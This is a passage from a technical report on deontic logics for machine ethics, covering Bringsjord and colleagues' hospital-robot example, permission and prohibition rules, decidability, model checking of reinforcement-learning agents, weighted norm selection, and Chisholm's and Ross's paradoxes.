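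If automated reasoning produces no verdict, the robot pauses and consults a team of human overseers. They settle the matter with an interactive system, such as Athena, that can call on theorem provers and programs that search for models. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic in Athena in 2005.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the method with a hospital ward. Robot 1 looks after a patient who is on life support but should recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose medication is very expensive. Each robot could do something harmful:

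- *term*: robot 1 ends its patient's life support without authorization, to obtain organs for five other people.
- *delay*: robot 2 delays its patient's pain medication, to save the hospital money.

There are four candidate codes. Two of them, called O and O\* in the original paper, are renamed B and B\* here to avoid confusion with the obligation operator.

| Code | Rule | What the robots ought to do |
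|---|---|---|
| J | J → O_1 term | Robot 1 ends life support |
| J\* | J\* → (J ∧ O_2 delay) | Robot 1 ends life support and robot 2 delays the medication |
| B | B → O_2 ¬delay | Robot 2 gives the medication on time |
| B\* | B\* → (B ∧ O_1 ¬term) | Robot 2 gives the medication on time and robot 1 maintains life support |

Four more rules attach a label to each combination of actions. For example, ([1]¬term ∧ [2]¬delay) → best.

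| | Robot 2 gives the medication on time | Robot 2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 maintains life support** | best | bad |
| **Robot 1 ends life support** | very bad | worst |

The labels are ordinary propositional letters rather than numbers because Bringsjord and colleagues did not want the example to presuppose utilitarianism. If the labels were values in one of Horty's models, they would determine the duties. Maintaining life support is better whatever robot 2 does, and giving the medication on time is better whatever robot 1 does, so the dominance ought would impose exactly the duties of B\*. The duties in J and J\* would contradict the values. The example therefore uses Horty's operators without his account of where duties come from.

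For each code, the overseers now use a theorem prover to check whether "best" follows from the code and the rules. It does for B\*, but not for J, J\* or B.

The "yes" depends on one more premise, that robots meet all their *stringent* obligations:

O_i O_i p → [i]p.

A stringent obligation is one that the agent ought to see to it that it has. As we will see, every duty in Murakami's logic is stringent. The proof for B\* is then short:

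1. B\* implies B and O_1 ¬term, and B implies O_2 ¬delay.
2. Both duties are stringent, so the premise yields [1]¬term and [2]¬delay.
3. The rule for this combination of actions yields "best".

### What each "no" asserts

A "no" means that no proof of "best" exists, however long one searches. An unfinished search cannot establish this, but a counter-model can.

All three counter-models can use the same four worlds, one for each combination of actions. The acceptable worlds for a robot are those where it does what the code requires, or all four if the code gives it no duty. In the worlds below, the code and all the rules are true and both robots fulfil their duties, but "best" is false.

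| Code | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ends life support, as it ought to | gives the medication, without a duty to | very bad |
| J\* | ends life support, as it ought to | delays the medication, as it ought to | worst |
| B | ends life support, without a duty not to | gives the medication, as it ought to | very bad |

B thus fails for a different reason from J and J\*. It requires nothing harmful, but it contains no rule for robot 1.

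Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under B\*, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. The "no" for B shows only that B does not guarantee the best outcome. Under B, robot 1 may still maintain life support even though it has no duty to, and then the outcome is the best one. Murakami, who presents the example as an application of her logic, says more cautiously that the system picks a code that produces a desirable outcome.

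An endless search isn't a concern in this example, because the logic has the finite model property. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend a theorem prover, Vampire, and a model finder, Paradox. Running two such programs side by side amounts to the procedure with two lists.

But their method allows overseers to choose any deontic logic, and they expect to need more expressive ones, for instance to formalize Asimov's First Law. In such a logic, a query whose correct answer is "no" may have only infinite counter-models, and both programs may then run forever. Their implementation also encodes the axioms and rules of a logic rather than its models, so on its own it can confirm only "yes" answers. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the 2005 work left open not only termination but also how to construct explicit proofs automatically and how to explain a failed search.

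### The assumption that robots do their duty

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate stringent obligations with the example of a meeting. You may have an obligation to arrive on time, but it is more demanding if you ought to see to it that you have that obligation. Horty's logic does not distinguish the two, because O_i O_i φ and O_i φ are equivalent. The following derivation is this report's own and uses the fact that O_i φ has the same truth value at every world of a relational model.

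- Suppose O_i φ is true at w. Then it is true at every world, including every world that is acceptable for agent i. So O_i O_i φ is true at w.
- Suppose O_i O_i φ is true at w. Then O_i φ is true at every world that is acceptable for agent i. By condition D2 there is at least one such world, and since O_i φ is true there, it is true at w as well.

The assumption about stringent obligations therefore amounts to O_i φ → [i]φ, which means that every robot fulfils every duty. An earlier section refuted this formula with a two-world model, so it is not a theorem. But Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that it is provable with some human help, because it has the same form as ◇□P → □P, a theorem of S5. The closest counterpart of that theorem in Murakami's logic is ◇O_i φ → O_i φ, which is provable, but its conclusion is that the robot has a duty, not that the robot fulfils it.

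The effect of the assumption depends on how one adds it. It is harmless as a premise about the actual situation. The premise is that the robots' control software carries out whatever their duties require, which engineers would have to verify separately. The queries then test the codes rather than the robots, by showing what would happen if robots obeyed the codes.

As an axiom, the assumption is much stronger, because necessitation applies to axioms:

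1. O_i φ → □O_i φ, since duties do not depend on what anyone does.
2. □(O_i φ → [i]φ), from the new axiom by necessitation.
3. O_i φ → □[i]φ, from lines 1 and 2 by K for □.
4. O_i φ → □φ, since whatever an agent sees to is true.

Every duty would then concern something already settled. Under B\*, robot 1 could not end life support, although the example starts from the premise that it can. Bringsjord and colleagues write that under their preferred code neither robot "can perform a misdeed". With the assumption as a premise, the correct conclusion is that neither robot does perform one.

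### "Permitted" and "not forbidden"

An action is permissible if P_i[i]a is true, which means that at least one acceptable choice of agent i guarantees a. It is forbidden if O_i ¬[i]a is true, which means that no acceptable choice guarantees a. Each formula is equivalent to the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true in any one model.

A robot, however, reasons from a code, and a code is usually true in many models. Take code B, which contains no rule for robot 1. In some of its models only maintaining life support is acceptable for robot 1, in others only ending it is, and in others both are. So B implies neither that robot 1 may end life support nor that it may not. "Permission is provable" and "prohibition is not provable" are therefore different conditions, and they lead to different rules for a robot:

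- **Permission rule:** perform an action only if there is a proof that it is permissible.
- **Prohibition rule:** perform an action unless there is a proof that it is forbidden.

Under code B, the prohibition rule lets robot 1 end its patient's life support. The permission rule, which Bringsjord and colleagues propose, prevents this. But it also prevents robot 1 from maintaining life support, because B does not imply that maintaining it is permissible. The robot can prove only that at least one of the two actions is permissible, which follows from D2.

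Now suppose that the logic is only semi-decidable. The table shows what happens under each rule if the code is consistent.

| What the code implies | Permission rule | Prohibition rule |
|---|---|---|
| The action is permissible | The search finds a proof and the robot acts | The search for a prohibition may never end |
| The action is forbidden | The search for a permission may never end, and the robot does not act | The search finds a proof and the robot refrains |
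| Neither | The search for a permission may never end, and the robot does not act | The search for a prohibition may never end |

Before it acts, a robot that follows the prohibition rule needs to know that there is no proof that the action is forbidden. If it waits until it knows this, it may never perform an action that the code permits. If it acts while the search is still running, it may do something forbidden because it has not yet found the proof.

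The permission rule is safer. If waiting is harmless, an endless search may keep the robot from doing something permissible, but never leads it to do something forbidden. In that case, a robot could follow the permission rule with a semi-decidable logic and still meet the requirement to take only permissible actions.

A robot can also alternate between searching for a proof that an action is permissible and searching for a proof that it is forbidden. If the code determines for every action whether it is permissible or forbidden, one of the two searches always ends, even in an undecidable logic. Bringsjord and colleagues expect that a realistic code would classify every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. If they are right, listing theorems is enough for questions about basic actions, and the argument for decidability is much weaker.

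But the people who write a code cannot foresee every situation, and robots most need help in the situations those people missed, where both searches may run forever. The robot should then consult its overseers, but it can never conclude that its automated reasoning has failed.

### When waiting is itself a wrong

In a STIT model, every agent makes a choice at every moment, and waiting counts as one. Suppose robot 2's patient is due for pain medication and the robot starts looking for a proof that giving it is permissible. If the search takes too long, the robot has delayed the medication, which B\* forbids. Applied consistently, the permission rule also requires a proof that waiting is permissible, but the robot has to wait while it looks for one.

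The rule about consulting humans has the same difficulty. Suspending behaviour would leave robot 1's patient on life support and robot 2's patient in pain.

The robot also needs negative answers because it must perform all obligatory actions. Before it stays idle, it has to establish that no duty requires it to do something else. A proof that staying idle is permissible would be enough, since a duty to do anything incompatible with staying idle would make it impermissible. But if the code does not imply that staying idle is permissible, the robot must instead check that the code implies no duty to act.

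Either acting or waiting can be wrong, and the robot's ethical code may not determine which. The robot needs to know when this is the case so that it can ask for help. If the logic is only semi-decidable, the robot may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, whereas a decision procedure always gives an answer.

### A time limit with a cautious default

An engineer can reply that no robot should search forever. The robot can stop after five seconds, choose the most cautious option and call a nurse. This works with any logic. Even a robot with a decidable logic would need such a time limit, because the decision procedure can take far too long.

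The reply is strongest if the designers prove in advance that the cautious option is permissible. Under B\*, robot 1 ought to maintain life support, and whatever is obligatory is permissible, so the designers can store a proof of P_1[1]¬term before the robot enters the ward. When a proof search about another action runs out of time, the robot keeps life support on, relying on the stored proof. This refutes the claim that a robot needs a decidable logic to act safely.

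A robot that runs out of time to search for a proof can rely on a stored one only if its fallback action is permissible in every situation where that might happen. Suppose that robot 2 must give its patient medication when a dose is due but must not exceed a daily maximum. Waiting is forbidden when a dose is due, and giving the medication is forbidden once the maximum is reached, so neither can be a general fallback. The designers could add a rule that calling a nurse is enough whenever the search runs out of time, but the robot's duties would then depend on how fast it reasons. A hospital might accept that, but somebody has to decide it, because it does not follow from the original code.

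When a time limit stops the proof search, the nurse who answers the robot's call cannot tell whether the action is permissible but has a long proof, is forbidden, or is left open by the code. A decision procedure can settle this if she lets the computation finish while she looks after the patient. If the code leaves the matter open, the procedure can produce two counter-models, one where the action is forbidden and one where it is permissible, from which the overseers can see what their code does not settle.

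Decidability also affects the choice of time limit. If a logic is undecidable, any limit that a designer can calculate from the query will cut off the search for some existing proofs. Otherwise, the robot could search until the limit and answer "no" if it had found nothing, which would be a decision procedure. For a decidable logic, a designer can calculate sufficient limits, although they may be too long to use on the ward.

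Designers can make better use of such limits before the robot starts work, when no patient is waiting. They can run the queries they consider important until each has an answer, then fill the gaps in the code. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a similar reason for proving that their logic of belief and obligation is decidable, which is to help people test the ethical behaviour of AI through theorem proving and model checking.

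### Duty checking

Lyon and van Berkel apply their proof-search algorithm to three kinds of question an agent might ask. In *duty checking*, the agent asks whether a particular duty follows from its other duties and the facts.

Yara has borrowed a hammer from Kai and promised to return it before noon. Let n be "Yara arrives at Kai's place before noon" and f "Yara goes on foot". The premises are:

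- O_y n: she ought to arrive before noon.
- ◇[y]¬n: she is able not to.
- ◇[y]f: she is able to walk.
- □(f → n): if she walks, she will arrive before noon.

The algorithm determines that "she ought to walk" (O_y f) does not follow, and it produces a counter-model with four worlds. Three of these worlds, each forming its own choice cell, are enough to refute the formula.

| World | Does Yara walk? | Does she arrive before noon? | Acceptable for Yara? |
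|---|---|---|---|
| u | no | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | no |
| z | no | yes | yes |

All four premises are true in this model, but O_y f is false because Yara does not walk at z, the only acceptable world. This explains the answer, since she can keep her promise another way, perhaps by taking the bus.

The same model shows that the premises do not imply that Yara *may* walk, because v is not acceptable. Nothing in the story counts against walking, yet a robot in her position that followed the permission rule would have to stay at home or ask for advice, so its designers would need to add explicit permissions for ordinary actions.

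If walking is the only way to arrive before noon, we can replace the last premise with □(n → f). The algorithm then finds a proof of O_y f. Suppose O_y f is false. Then Yara does not walk at some acceptable world. By O_y n, she arrives before noon at that world, so by the new premise she also walks there, which is a contradiction.

### Compliance checking

In *compliance checking*, an agent considering an action asks whether it conflicts with a duty. Lyon and van Berkel test whether the premises imply a duty to the contrary. Testing whether the action is logically consistent with the duties would not be enough, because a violation can pass that test. If Jade the cyclist ought to keep left, a description of her keeping right is still consistent with that duty.

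Suppose that Yara can go on foot or by car and wonders whether taking the car complies with her promise. The premises are her promise, O_y n, and her options, ◇[y]f ∧ ◇[y]car. They do not imply that she ought not to take the car, O_y ¬car, so taking it complies.

An action is thus compliant if its prohibition is not provable from the premises. Lyon and van Berkel call such an action permissible, which is true only in the weak sense that the premises do not forbid it. The premises do not imply P_y car either, because they are also true in a model where only walking is acceptable.

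The difference matters when the agent learns something new. Suppose roadworks would make Yara late if she drove, written □(car → ¬n). With this premise, O_y ¬car follows, so taking the car no longer complies. New premises can overturn a finding of compliance, but they never invalidate a proof of permission. If the premises omit a relevant fact, even a decision procedure will clear an action that the fact would have ruled out.

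The query also needs a small change when a result does not depend on one agent alone. Suppose Jane ought not to light a candle, O_j ¬[j]lit, but somebody else may. The premises do not imply O_j ¬lit, because the candle can be lit at a world where Jane fulfils her duty. The test as stated would therefore wrongly classify Jane's lighting the candle as compliant. Asking whether the premises imply O_j ¬[j]lit avoids this error. In Yara's case the two queries have the same answer, because whether she takes the car depends only on her own choice.

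### Joint-fulfilment checking

In *joint-fulfilment checking*, the agent asks whether it can fulfil all its duties under the circumstances. Yara has also promised to pick up a package for her friend Lisa. Let p be "the package is picked up". The post office closes at noon, and if she goes there she cannot reach Kai in time:

O_y n, O_y p and □([y]p → ¬[y]n).

The two duties are consistent with each other, and the fact about the post office is consistent too. The question is whether all three formulas can be true together. The algorithm proves that they cannot:

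1. By D2, some world v is acceptable for Yara.
2. By D3, Yara's whole choice cell around v is acceptable. Since n and p are true at every acceptable world, [y]n and [y]p are both true at v.
3. By the third premise, [y]p and [y]n cannot both be true at v, which is a contradiction.

Contradictory premises are dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs, because every formula follows from them, including P_1[1]term. A robot that followed the permission rule could then prove that it may end its patient's life support. It should therefore check that its premises are consistent before it relies on any proof from them.

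To confirm that its premises are consistent, a robot must establish that no proof of a contradiction exists, which requires a model. Lyon and van Berkel assume consistent premises in the other two tasks and note that the same proof search can test this assumption. In an undecidable logic, a robot might never be able to confirm that its premises are consistent, even when they are.

The proof shows that Yara cannot keep both promises, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them. Somebody has to withdraw or weaken one of the duties before she can get any guidance from the logic.

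## What decidability does not guarantee

Yara's questions were easy because a handful of worlds was enough to settle them. For harder questions, a decision procedure still guarantees a correct answer, but it may take a long time. An answer that is correct in the logic can still be wrong about what the robot ought to do. The logic also doesn't ensure that the robot's program will act on the answer.

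### Answers that come too late

Deciding Horty's logic is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, so the size of its counter-models has no polynomial bound. Filtration gives a bound of 2ⁿ worlds for a formula with n subformulas. The table shows the memory a program would need to record whether one propositional letter is true at each of 2ⁿ worlds.

| Subformulas | Worlds, at most | Memory for one letter |
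|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 131 kilobytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 144 petabytes |
| 80 | about 1.2 septillion | 151 zettabytes |

Every premise the robot reasons from counts towards n. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot would have at most four million premises. With four million subformulas, the limit on the number of worlds has over 1.2 million digits.

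They were nevertheless confident that machines could already reason fast enough over sets of this size once the domain was fixed. They also pointed to competitions in which theorem provers kept getting faster. But they conceded that finding proofs would be slow in the more expressive logics their programme was likely to need.

The worst-case theorem is consistent with their confidence, because it shows only that hard formulas exist, not that anyone will write one. Hardness proofs typically use formulas that force a model to contain an exponentially large table, and there is no reason for a hospital's rules to include such formulas. Satisfiability in propositional logic is NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. The number of formulas is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a million separate facts about a floor plan may be easy to reason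 with, while a single formula of a few hundred symbols may be hard.

A decision procedure that works well on typical formulas may still miss a deadline on an unusual one, and an unusual emergency may produce such a formula. For Horty's logic, there is also little evidence of how quickly typical formulas can be decided, because Lyon and van Berkel reported no running times.

### Checking one model instead of all of them

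Designers who have a model of the robot and its surroundings can use model checking, which usually takes much less computation than deciding validity. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* gives a model-checking algorithm for the dominance ought. The algorithm takes as input a finite automaton with weighted transitions. Each run of the automaton is a history, and its value depends on the weights along it. For a car, the weights could be times to collision, and the value of a history could be the shortest of these times. Adding up positive weights would not work, because every endless history could then have infinite value, which would make every future ideal.

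The algorithm checks whether the agent has a given duty at the start:

1. For each action available at the start, find the lowest and highest value of any history that begins with it.
2. Discard an action if some other action's lowest value is above its highest value.
3. For each remaining action, use an ordinary temporal model checker to test whether every history that begins with it satisfies the formula.

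The agent has the duty if every remaining action passes. Apart from the time needed to find the lowest and highest values, the running time is proportional to the number of actions and the size of the automaton. It grows exponentially only with the length of the formula, which is usually short for a single duty.

Step 2 does not quite match Horty's definition. When refraining from the bet is worth 10 and gambling leads to 10 or 0, refraining strictly dominates. But its lowest value only equals the highest value of gambling, so the algorithm keeps both actions and fails to derive the duty to refrain. The algorithm also compares all outcomes at once instead of separately for each combination of the other agents' choices, so it fails to derive robot 1's duty to give its medicine when the two robots' medicines work well together. Both errors are easy to repair, but the second repair requires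 a separate comparison for every such combination.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) applies model checking to agents that learn from rewards. The agent moves between states, and its action determines the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward. In the paper's logic, the agent ought to see to whatever its optimal policy guarantees. To check a duty, the algorithm computes this policy, deletes every action the policy does not choose, and passes the result to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

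In one test, a model of a cart that balances a pole was checked against seven obligations. The model had 50,000 states and over three million transitions, and each obligation took between 20 and 25 seconds to check. That is fast enough for designers, but too slow for a robot that has to check every action before performing it.

In a smaller example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, and strong winds blow it off course in 30 per cent of its moves. Under the policy with the highest expected reward, it almost always flies over a children's playground. Since duties in this logic come from rewards, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground.

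Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore separately require the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. Their second algorithm adjusts the policy to make compliance more likely while the probability is below this threshold, and to increase the reward once the threshold is met. The drone's expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120, and the probability settles around 0.75.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that meets such a requirement and improve it one state at a time. Their program took less than 0.16 seconds in every reported case, but the models had only four and six states. The program can also stop at a policy that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Random exploration helps, but in the harder test on the larger model, the program found the best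 policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The printed algorithm can also accept a policy that violates the requirement. Before it changes an action, it checks whether the requirement would still hold if the agent took the new action once and then returned to its old policy. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a medicine but earns more reward while it waits, and its current policy is to deliver at once. Waiting once and then delivering passes the check, so the algorithm changes the policy to waiting. The robot then waits every time and never delivers. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to recompute the probability for the new policy before accepting it.

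### Choosing the least serious violation

A robot may only need to find the action that breaks the fewest or least important norms, rather than work out everything that follows from its code. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni 2026) translates the search for such an action into *weighted partial MaxSAT*. In this problem, some propositional formulas must be true, others carry a weight, and a solver looks for the assignment that gives the false weighted formulas the lowest total weight. The problem is NP-hard, but mature solvers exist for it.

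In one of their examples, a car has an emergency vehicle behind it. The first norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. The second, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist.

| | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move right** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Stay in lane** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

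Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case, so the car should stay in its lane. If there is no cyclist, staying in the lane is the wrong choice given the facts.

The translation takes polynomial time under two conditions:

- **Decision-soundness:** the agent has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts, the norms and the agents' beliefs.
- **Locality:** the agent controls, or has a belief about, whether each norm is in force and whether what it requires is the case. The conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs.

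The car's norms are not local, because they depend on whether a cyclist is there, which is a fact about the road. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite them as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". The car can now calculate the exact cost of each decision. If its beliefs about the fixed facts are true, the best decision relative to its beliefs is also the best relative to the facts.

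This agreement comes partly from changing the norms. If there is no cyclist but the car cannot rule one out, staying in its lane no longer violates any norm, even though it needlessly holds up an ambulance. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so we don't yet know how large a code of norms it can handle.

*Defeasible deontic logic* is fast because it restricts the language. Its rules hold by default, and stronger rules can override weaker ones. For example, one rule could require robot 2 to give the medication when a dose is due, and a stronger rule could forbid this once the patient has reached the daily maximum. When a dose is due, the rules imply that the robot ought to give it. If we add the fact that the patient has reached the maximum, they imply instead that the robot ought not to give it. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that an algorithm can compute all the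 conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in linear time. The rules work with single statements and their negations, so they cannot express everything that a STIT formula can.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) connects a reasoner of this kind to a learning agent. A normative supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms into defeasible rules, and the SPINdle prover derives what follows from them. The supervisor then removes noncompliant actions.

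### A consistent code that becomes contradictory

A decision procedure for the wrong logic gives wrong answers, however fast it runs. Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL makes some reasonable codes contradictory. In Bringsjord and colleagues' version of his example, a doctor called Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery but does not. Let s be "Jones performs the surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it".

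1. Os. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.

All four can clearly be true together. But SDL derives a contradiction from them:

5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by K.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
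8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by D, which contradicts line 7.

Writing line 3 as O(¬s → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but the line then adds nothing because it already follows from line 1. So does O(¬s → t), since s implies both conditionals. The code would therefore give no guidance about what Jones should say if he does not operate.

The same derivation works in Murakami's logic with O_j in place of O, where j is Jones. The third premise is also strange in this logic because duties do not depend on what anyone does, so failing to do something cannot create a new duty at the same moment.

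A robot that assists Jones could therefore start with a consistent code, learn that he will not operate, and then have contradictory premises, from which it could prove that any action is permissible. Running a decision procedure would reveal the contradiction, but the overseers would then look for a conflict in the code, which is itself consistent. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, because people will sometimes fail in their duties even if robots never do. They wrote that they were working on logics that can handle it.

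Adding time to the logic resolves only some conflicts between duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to place an order at the next step. The second duty comes after the violation, so the two duties do not conflict. But Jones has to speak to the patient before the surgery would take place, so adding time does not resolve that case.

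### Conditional duties

Another solution is to treat "if he does not operate, he ought not to tell" as a single conditional obligation, written O_j(¬t | ¬s), rather than as an ordinary conditional with O¬t inside it. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, O_i(p | q) means that p is true throughout every choice of agent i that is optimal when we ignore all histories where q is false. Suppose that Jones has four choices, each with one outcome:

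| Jones's choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Operates and tells the patient | 4 |
| Operates without telling the patient | 3 |
| Neither operates nor tells the patient that he will | 1 |
| Tells the patient that he will operate, but does not | 0 |

The best choice is to operate and tell the patient, so O_j s and O_j(t | s) are true. If we ignore the histories where he operates, the best choice is to say nothing, so O_j(¬t | ¬s) is true too. All three remain true without contradiction if he does not operate, because O_j ¬t does not follow from O_j(¬t | ¬s) and ¬s.

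But a robot also needs the step that caused the contradiction. When it learns that Jones will not operate, it has to conclude that he now ought not to promise the surgery. Logicians call this *factual detachment*. Engesser and Ciabattoni note that it is difficult to handle in logics based on ranking outcomes. *Input/output logics*, which treat norms as rules that turn facts into duties, allow it. With added constraints, they can also handle some conflicts and duties that arise from violations, but according to Engesser and Ciabattoni they work less well for dilemmas and for norms that depend on beliefs.

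Engesser and Ciabattoni's own logic allows detachment and tolerates conflicts. Conditional norms are explicit formulas, and a norm produces a duty only when its condition is true. If Jones does not operate, the prohibition on telling the patient comes into force, but the duty to tell does not. Even if an action were both obligatory and forbidden, no contradiction would follow.

We can apply their weights to this case by giving the duty to operate a weight of 3 and each of the norms about telling the patient a weight of 1. The choices in the table then have total violation weights of 0, 1, 3 and 4, in that order. If Jones does not operate, saying nothing has a lower total than making a false promise, whatever positive weights we choose. With many interacting norms, though, someone has to choose the weights carefully, because several minor violations can together outweigh a major one.

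### Ross's paradox and unwelcome theorems

Ross's paradox also arises for the dominance ought, so a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Any choice that guarantees p also guarantees p ∨ q, so O_i p → O_i(p ∨ q) follows from the last of Murakami's axioms.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a problem that "ought to do p" implies "ought to do p or q". Von Wright first thought this theorem odd and later saw no paradox in it. An agent that ought to post a letter still violates that duty if it burns the letter, and the theorem does not imply that it may burn it. The danger arises if a robot considers only one proven duty and looks for the easiest way to fulfil it. A robot that ought to give a patient a medicine also ought to give it or throw it away, and throwing it away may be quicker. The robot must therefore check an action against all its duties. People who read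 its proofs also need to know that "ought to do p or q" does not offer a choice between them.

Murakami says in her 2007 slides that the paradox affects every *monotonic* deontic logic, meaning every logic in which Op → Oq is a theorem whenever p → q is. Supporters of STIT claim to avoid it by requiring that the agent could have acted otherwise, as the deliberative stit does. She replies that a stronger version returns once we add the principle that an agent must be able to do what it ought to do.

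The deliberative ought from an earlier section adds the condition ◇¬p to O_i p, so an agent can only be obliged to do what it could avoid doing. This does little to block the unwanted inference from a duty to post the letter to a duty to post or burn it. The inference fails only if the agent cannot avoid doing one or the other, and an agent can normally leave the letter on the table.

Murakami proposes an operator that requires the agent's choice to exactly match what the formula describes. Posting a letter is narrower than posting or burning it, so an obligation to post the letter does not imply an obligation to post or burn it. She also reports that her logic of such operators is axiomatizable and decidable, so avoiding Ross's paradox does not require giving up decidability.

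Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid the paradox by allowing duties only about single letters and other norms, so O(p ∨ q) is not a formula of their language. This restriction also makes their basic logic, without beliefs, much easier to decide than Horty's, since satisfiability is NP-complete. But the language cannot directly express a genuine duty to do one of two things, such as Rick's duty to invite A or B.

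An unwelcome theorem may also reveal a fault in the rules being formalized rather than in the logic. Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, makes a car responsible only for potential accidents that involve it. According to *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, RSS therefore lets a car refrain from refraining from helping to cause an accident between two other cars, for example by braking repeatedly. In the logic of the deliberative stit, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so the car may help to cause the accident. One can question whether "not the car's concern" means "the car may refrain from refraining", but the derivation shows the designers which reading they need to rule out.

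### From formulas to programs

Even with a suitable logic, someone has to establish that the robot's program does what the logic requires. Suppose the only duty is O_1 ¬term, which forbids robot 1 from ending its patient's life support. No algorithm can determine, for every possible control program, whether it will ever violate this duty.

For any program M, we can build a controller that keeps life support on while it runs M and ends life support if M halts. The controller violates its duty exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could check every controller would therefore also determine which programs halt, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The difficulty comes entirely from the programs, since the formula is as simple as a duty can be.

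In 2014, Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler used the halting problem to construct a variant of the trolley problem in which a robot has two choices, one clearly better, but no algorithm can work out which. This kind of result concerns an infinite family of cases, since in any single case either a program that always picks left or one that always picks right makes the correct choice. The difficulty also lies in the facts rather than the ethics, because a robot with a decidable logic could prove "if program M halts, I ought to turn left" without being able to determine whether M halts.

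However, designers do not have to check every possible program and can write one that is easy to check, such as a controller with finitely many states, for which model checking is decidable. Using only programs that always halt is not enough. For example, a controller might read a number n, run M for n steps and end life support if M has halted by then. This controller always halts, so running it shows what it does for any given n. But whether it ends life support for *some* n still depends on whether M ever halts.

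A real robot has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle. But speed is again a problem in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Designers can instead require a proof of compliance for each program and reject any program without one. Like the permission rule for actions, this requirement will exclude some harmless programs.

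They can also verify only a filter that blocks forbidden actions, such as the normative supervisor, and leave the rest of the program unchecked. The filter then has to stay in place, because an agent trained with it may not learn to follow the rules itself. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas trained agents in 24 small grid worlds where collecting coins earned a reward, but the agents had to have a probability above 0.75 of avoiding coins. During training, a filter blocked every action that would violate this requirement. For some initial reward estimates, an agent that learned only to increase its reward would comply with an average probability below 0.2 once the filter was removed.

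Giving up logic would not remove the computational problems. Jakob Stenseke analysed the complexity of problems that arise in consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most are difficult to solve in a reasonable time. A robot that calculates consequences, for example, must cope with uncertainty, the number of possible combinations of actions and other agents' strategies.

Finally, a proof is only as reliable as its premises. Suppose the car in Engesser and Ciabattoni's example wrongly believes that there is no cyclist. Under the rewritten norms it ought to move right, and it violates none of them when it hits the cyclist. Their result that subjective and objective decisions agree assumes that the car has no such false belief, which depends on its sensors and cannot be guaranteed by a proof.

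The same is true of model checking. The 50,000-state model of the cart and pole is an approximation built from recorded runs, and the drone's duties depend on the assumption that the wind disrupts 30 per cent of its moves. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proofs to tests, but people estimate wind strength and sensor failure rates from past trials, so the conclusions of a proof that relies on these figures are uncertain too.
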